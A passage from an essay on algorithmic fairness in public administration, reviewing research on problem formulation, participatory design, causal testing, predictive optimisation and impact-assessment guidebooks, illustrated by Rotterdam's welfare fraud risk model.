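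The staff changed the target because data were missing, expensive or awkward to combine, and they did not openly debate the changes as an ethical matter. CarCorp adopted the credit industry's number mainly because it had some of those numbers, which is good evidence that institutional records can shape a definition before anyone measures fairness. The case also suggests that one review at the start would not be enough. A committee could have approved "improving lead quality" without hearing about the cut-off of 500, so reviewers would need to return whenever the target changed.

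Passi and Barocas studied one unfinished project in detail, though they saw similar changes in others at the company. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) makes the reviewer's job more specific by dividing problem formulation into choosing the target, the inputs and the people to make predictions about. It leaves to future work the procedures for checking whether those choices are valid.

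### Who describes the problem

In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020), Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues want the people a system will affect to help describe the problem. Their main example is American software that selected patients with complex medical needs for extra care. Its designers used past spending to measure need. Black patients often had less access to care and therefore spent less, so the software wrongly rated many of them as low-risk.

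Martin and colleagues think this probably would not have happened if black patients had helped formulate the problem. Someone who has struggled to see a doctor knows that a small medical bill does not prove good health, so the claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

The method they propose, community based system dynamics, begins with a diagram. Participants write down the things that matter and draw arrows between them. A plus sign on an arrow means that two things rise or fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls as the other rises. In lending, a higher average credit score leads to more loans, repayments raise the score and defaults lower it. The group then decides what accumulates over time and at what rate. For borrowers, the sum might be:

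borrowers next year = borrowers now + new loans − loans paid off − defaults

If a lender starts the year with 1,000 borrowers and gains 200, while 120 pay off their loans and 30 default, it would have 1,050 borrowers the next year. A computer can repeat this calculation over many years to show how a change would spread through the system. The method is also meant to teach participants to build their own models, which goes further than asking for their opinions.

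In Rotterdam, a recipient might have drawn arrows from "investigation" to "money worries", then to "missed appointments", and back to "investigation". Missed appointments were among the model's variables, and a data scientist looking at a single year's file could take them for a sign of fraud even if an earlier investigation had helped to cause them. The group might also have decided that the real problem was overpayments, which leave people in debt whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

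Researchers have used the method on food supply, mental health and alcohol abuse, but Martin and colleagues report no trial on a machine learning project. The method is also a kind of formalisation, with its own variables and equations. Its advantage is that residents could challenge the office's description before the office spent money on it. But the city would still choose whom to invite, and people comfortable with diagrams might dominate the discussion.

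### Looking for causes instead of scores

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) accept the goal of reducing crime but question whether courts should pursue it by predicting who will offend. American courts have used some form of risk assessment since the 1920s, when professionals interviewed offenders to find suitable treatment. From the 1970s, statistical tools relied on facts such as age and criminal record, which predict reoffending but cannot be changed by a court. Later tools brought back factors a court might help change, such as unemployment and drug use. Barabas and colleagues worry that machine learning will lead courts back to prediction alone.

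A predictor can use any fact correlated with reoffending, whether or not it is a cause. If unemployed people reoffend more often, it doesn't follow that finding them jobs would help. Decisions can also make predictions come true. Barabas and colleagues cite research in which high bail, which often leads to detention, increased reoffending in the long run. A judge who sets high bail because of a high score may therefore help cause the crime the score predicted.

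They propose using machine learning to find possible causes, then testing these with causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating the effect of an action. Suppose a court sends text reminders to 500 defendants chosen at random from 1,000. If 10 per cent of those who get a reminder miss their hearing, compared with 15 per cent of the others, the texts prevented about 25 missed hearings. Even a perfect prediction of who would miss court could not have shown that the reminders had this effect.

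Rotterdam could have tested a clearer letter or a partly completed form in the same way. If overpayments had fallen, the city would have had less reason to score anyone. Neither change would have stopped deliberate fraud, and the city would still have decided what counted as an overpayment.

Looking for causes can also require intimate information. By the 1990s, some American risk assessments covered self-esteem and psychological disorders so that courts could choose suitable treatment. Rotterdam's files contained similar facts, such as whether psychological problems kept someone from working. An office might need to know this to excuse a recipient from applying for jobs, but Rotterdam's model used it to estimate the risk of fraud. A city that collects such information to help people would need a firm rule against using it to investigate them.

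### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls on developers to justify prediction before they use it. The paper defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. For example, a college might admit students based on their predicted first-year grades. If the college instead trained a model to copy its admissions officers' past decisions, it would be automating their judgment, which the paper treats separately.

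Their argument rests on seven flaws that they think engineers cannot easily remove. The table applies each one to Rotterdam.

| Flaw | How it might apply in Rotterdam |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A high score does not show whether an investigation would do more good than advice. |
| The target differs from what people care about | Known fraud is only the fraud that officials found. |
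| The training data differ from the people scored later | Past cases reflected whom the office had chosen to investigate. |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | The city's own documents suggested that the model was little better than random selection. |
| Technical fixes do not remove the causes of group disparities | Removing sex as a variable would not change why officials distrusted single mothers. |
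| Proper appeals use up the promised savings | Staff would have to explain a score based on 315 variables. |
| People change their behaviour | A recipient might stop telling her caseworker about her health. |

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation. They chose eight important ones that were documented well enough to criticise, including COMPAS and a child-protection tool, and found some evidence of all seven flaws in each. In 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, though, the evidence was partial or came from their own analysis or a similar system. The results are a good reason to ask developers about all seven flaws, but they do not show that every predictive optimisation system has them.

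Rotterdam's model is a doubtful fit for their definition. It used machine learning to make decisions about individuals, but it was arguably estimating whether someone was already claiming unlawfully, which it learned to do from officials' past findings. Wang and colleagues accept that the boundaries blur in practice, and they cite another Dutch fraud system, which led to the childcare benefits scandal, as an example of failing to provide appeals. Most of the flaws apply to Rotterdam's model whether or not it fits the definition.

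Critics usually have to prove that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues would instead treat predictive optimisation as illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer and would stop those who cannot do so satisfactorily. The standard would be stricter for a government than for a travel agency choosing whom to send advertisements, because a welfare recipient cannot take her claim elsewhere.

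If Rotterdam had needed to show before launch that its model clearly outperformed random selection, it would probably have failed, and the project might have ended there. If 10 per cent of recipients had an irregularity, checking 1,000 people at random would find about 100 cases, and a slightly better model might find 120. The city would then have had to argue that 20 more cases justified a system that singled out young migrant mothers.

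Random selection resembles the partial lottery, one of the alternatives Wang and colleagues recommend, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. They suggest it mainly for scarce benefits such as college places. Using it for investigations would spread the burden evenly, but many people would still be questioned without having given cause for suspicion.

### Reading the categories first

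Van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have found the bias before launch by studying the model's categories. The table shows some variables from a list an alderman published in 2021, with the most important variable set at 100.

| Variable | Relative importance | Removed in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
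| Days excused from job applications for medical reasons | 13.82 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Sex | 9.90 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | Yes |

They connect these variables with the history of Dutch welfare. From the 1970s and 1980s, governments increasingly made benefits depend on people's efforts to find work, and often portrayed those who could not comply as exploiting the system. Later debates about integration contrasted hard-working Dutch citizens with supposedly inactive migrants. The historian Chelsea Schields traces a link between race, family and welfare to publicly funded research in the 1970s, which associated Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and dependence on benefits. Van Schie and colleagues think an official who knew this history would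 have recognised the variables about language and family as warning signs.

They argue persuasively that somebody should have questioned the list. Hardly any of the variables were directly connected with fraud, and the model had no data on how much money people received or whether they met the legal conditions for it. An official could have noticed this without knowing any history, by asking what a mother's age at first childbirth has to do with her entitlement. The history adds a reason to expect such variables to harm migrant mothers in particular.

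Even so, officials could have learned less from the list in 2017 than a reader can now. Importance figures exist only after someone has trained a model, so at the start officials would have seen 315 variable names with no sign of which mattered most. The figures also don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the score, and the reporters had to run the model to find out. Van Schie and colleagues show that the categories resemble older prejudices, but not that those prejudices led Accenture or the city to choose them.

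The 2021 changes show why reviewers should look at the whole list. The city removed sex but kept the mother's age at first childbirth, which applies only to women who have had children.

Another Dutch system shows that officials can change categories before launch. While testing their Crime Anticipation System, the police used the share of residents with a non-Western migration background to estimate where crime would occur. They dropped this variable before using the system nationally in 2017. But van Schie and colleagues say the system still relies on past crime reports, which human bias heavily influences.

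Van Schie and colleagues analysed Rotterdam's categories when they already knew what the reporters had found. To test the method fairly, historians could study the variables in several systems and write down which groups they expect each system to harm before seeing the results of its bias tests. Comparing their predictions with the results would show whether the history helps people foresee bias or mainly helps them explain it afterwards.

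### A guidebook for public agencies

The Situate AI Guidebook covers all four moments. It contains 132 questions to help agencies decide whether to develop or use a proposed AI tool. Kawakami and colleagues developed it between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people, including agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates. Most of the 32 came from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups.

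| Topic | Questions | Example, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | What evidence is there that the problem exists? |
| Society and law | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modelling | 18 | Has the meaning of the data changed over time? |
| Running the tool | 24 | Who will monitor it after launch? |

A facilitator first chooses the topics and decides whom to invite. The group then discusses a shorter selection of questions. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main arguments against it and any further work needed. The agency publishes the report and invites comments at public meetings and online.

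For another question, staff imagine that the tool works perfectly and consider what new problems this would create. In Rotterdam, a perfect model would have found every unlawful claim, and the city might then have tried to recover money from many more people with little income. Staff who had considered this might have preferred to prevent overpayments.

One participant described a situation close to Rotterdam's. Agency leaders had asked the participant's team for an algorithm to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. The team tried to "get them away from this" because the algorithm would have produced many false positives, and investigations were highly intrusive. Technical staff can therefore object early without a guidebook, but a formal discussion might give them a better chance of being heard.

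The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook. In their paper, Kawakami and colleagues report how participants helped design it, but not whether it led any agency to make better decisions. They still label it a work in progress on its website.

### Can participants stop a project?

One community advocate told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies tend to consult residents late, so that "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". Even people who are consulted early may have no control over what happens. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council before the live pilot, but went ahead after the Council told it to stop.

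The guidebook does not solve this problem. Kawakami and colleagues intend it mainly for agency staff, and many residents would see the report only after those staff had made their recommendation. An early version required everyone at the workshop to agree before a project could go ahead. Kawakami and colleagues dropped this requirement because participants thought it impractical and unnecessary. An opponent's objection would still appear in the report, where journalists or councillors could use it, but it would not bind the agency.

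Power also matters inside an agency. One frontline worker wanted the meetings to be compulsory because busy colleagues might skip them and those who volunteered might not be typical. Two suggested that frontline staff meet on their own first, since many social workers avoid confrontation and might keep quiet in front of their managers.

A veto would give participants real control, but a small panel might not represent other residents and could block a useful service. A city could instead agree not to sign a contract until elected councillors had debated the panel's objections and voted in public. The councillors might still overrule the panel, but residents would know who had done so and could vote them out.

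### Can early review become another form to fill in?

Kawakami and colleagues worried about box-ticking, so they avoided yes-or-no questions. This makes box-ticking harder, but a department that has already chosen a supplier can give thoughtful answers and still buy the system. Even the shortened section on goals has 19 questions, and an agency in a hurry might leave answering them to one junior employee.

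Legal requirements may not ensure that the people affected by a system are consulted. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) describes a toolkit designed to help companies follow the European Union's AI Act. Its designers wanted it to guide teams through consulting the people affected, which they considered essential even though the Act does not explicitly require it. The toolkit is mainly for product managers, who can divide the compliance tasks among their staff. A company that wanted only to obey the law could do the required tasks and skip the consultation.

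Another early-stage tool, Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), is for organisations without large technical teams. It recommends talking to the people a system is most likely to affect, ideally when the project is still an idea, so that the organisation can rethink it or reduce its harms. This is cheaper than statistical testing and could reach decisions that a bias audit would miss. But the toolkit is based on the premise that these conversations reveal the important effects, and an evaluation would have to test that premise.

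Governments seldom collect the information needed to judge whether such reviews work. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that rules for governing AI are common among American states, but that few states systematically measure what their systems achieve. Government Technology reports that the assessment rated only seven states as established in this area. An agency that does not measure its services before and after introducing a system cannot know whether an early review improved them. The agency could at least record how many proposals the review stopped or substantially changed. If there were none after several years, officials would have good reason to suspect that the review was only paperwork.

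### Harms that nobody foresaw

Some failures are predictable enough for an early review to catch. Kawakami and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a fraud detection system for more than two years before discovering that over 90 per cent of its accusations were false. The agency could have tested the system on a few hundred closed cases before accusing anybody, and the test would probably have revealed such a high error rate.

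In Amsterdam, by contrast, the first tests of Smart Check showed a bias against migrants, but the bias reversed in the live pilot. Anyone who knew the history of Dutch welfare would have expected the initial bias but not the reversal, and no analysis of the model's categories could reliably have predicted both.

The explanations and appeals that Narayanan wants can help with such surprises because they apply once a system is in use, whereas impact assessments and consultation mostly take place during design. The independent complaints bodies that Gansky and McDonald propose would serve a similar purpose. An early review can help if it sets the conditions under which the agency would stop using the system. Rotterdam could have promised to suspend its model if it did no better than random checks after six months, or if investigators wrongly suspected one group much more often than another.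 Such limits would have been easier to agree on before officials had spent money on the system and defended it in public.

### Refusing to build

The simplest way to intervene early is to refuse to build the system, and people refuse for different reasons. The team asked to predict fraud objected partly because the tool would have made too many mistakes, a problem that better technology might one day fix. Other systems are objectionable even if they work. Passi and Barocas describe how some American universities predict which discounts will attract which students. A university can divide a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four discounts of $5,000 for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. If each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year for four years, the university gains $240,000. More accurate predictions would make it easier to move financial aid away from the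 poor.

In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) uses the term "algorithmic reformism" for continuing to adjust algorithms without addressing the problems they are supposed to solve. In his view, large technology companies control the money, hardware and staff needed to build algorithms, so fairer formulas will not give the public control over how organisations use them. His argument is a good reason to ask who benefits from a project, but it gives little help in deciding which projects to refuse. The argument also fits a welfare office less well than a technology company, because elected politicians can cancel the office's contracts.

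Refusing a model leaves the existing way of making decisions in place. Balch observes that even the most opaque bureaucracy has a person operating it, while algorithms often produce decisions with nobody actively involved. But that person may be unfair. Amsterdam's caseworkers also made mistakes that affected some groups more than others, and Rotterdam's model learned from cases that officials had selected. If Rotterdam had refused the model in 2017, some migrant mothers might have avoided an investigation, while others would have faced one because a caseworker distrusted them.

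Wang and colleagues accept this point. They say that removing prediction from a failing institution doesn't address the causes of its failure, and that a flawed system may even be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do serious harm. How a system compares with the alternatives depends on what it would replace. Suppose a city already investigates 1,000 people a year. If it wants software only to choose those people, refusing the software leaves the choice to someone else. If it wants software so that it can investigate 5,000 people, refusal spares 4,000 people an investigation.

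A city that refuses a model can also apply its objections to its own staff. A caseworker who treats weak Dutch language skills or early motherhood as a sign of fraud is using some of the same categories as Rotterdam's model, without writing them down. Rotterdam could have told caseworkers to record a reason related to benefits entitlement before opening an investigation, then had someone outside the department read a random sample of those reasons.
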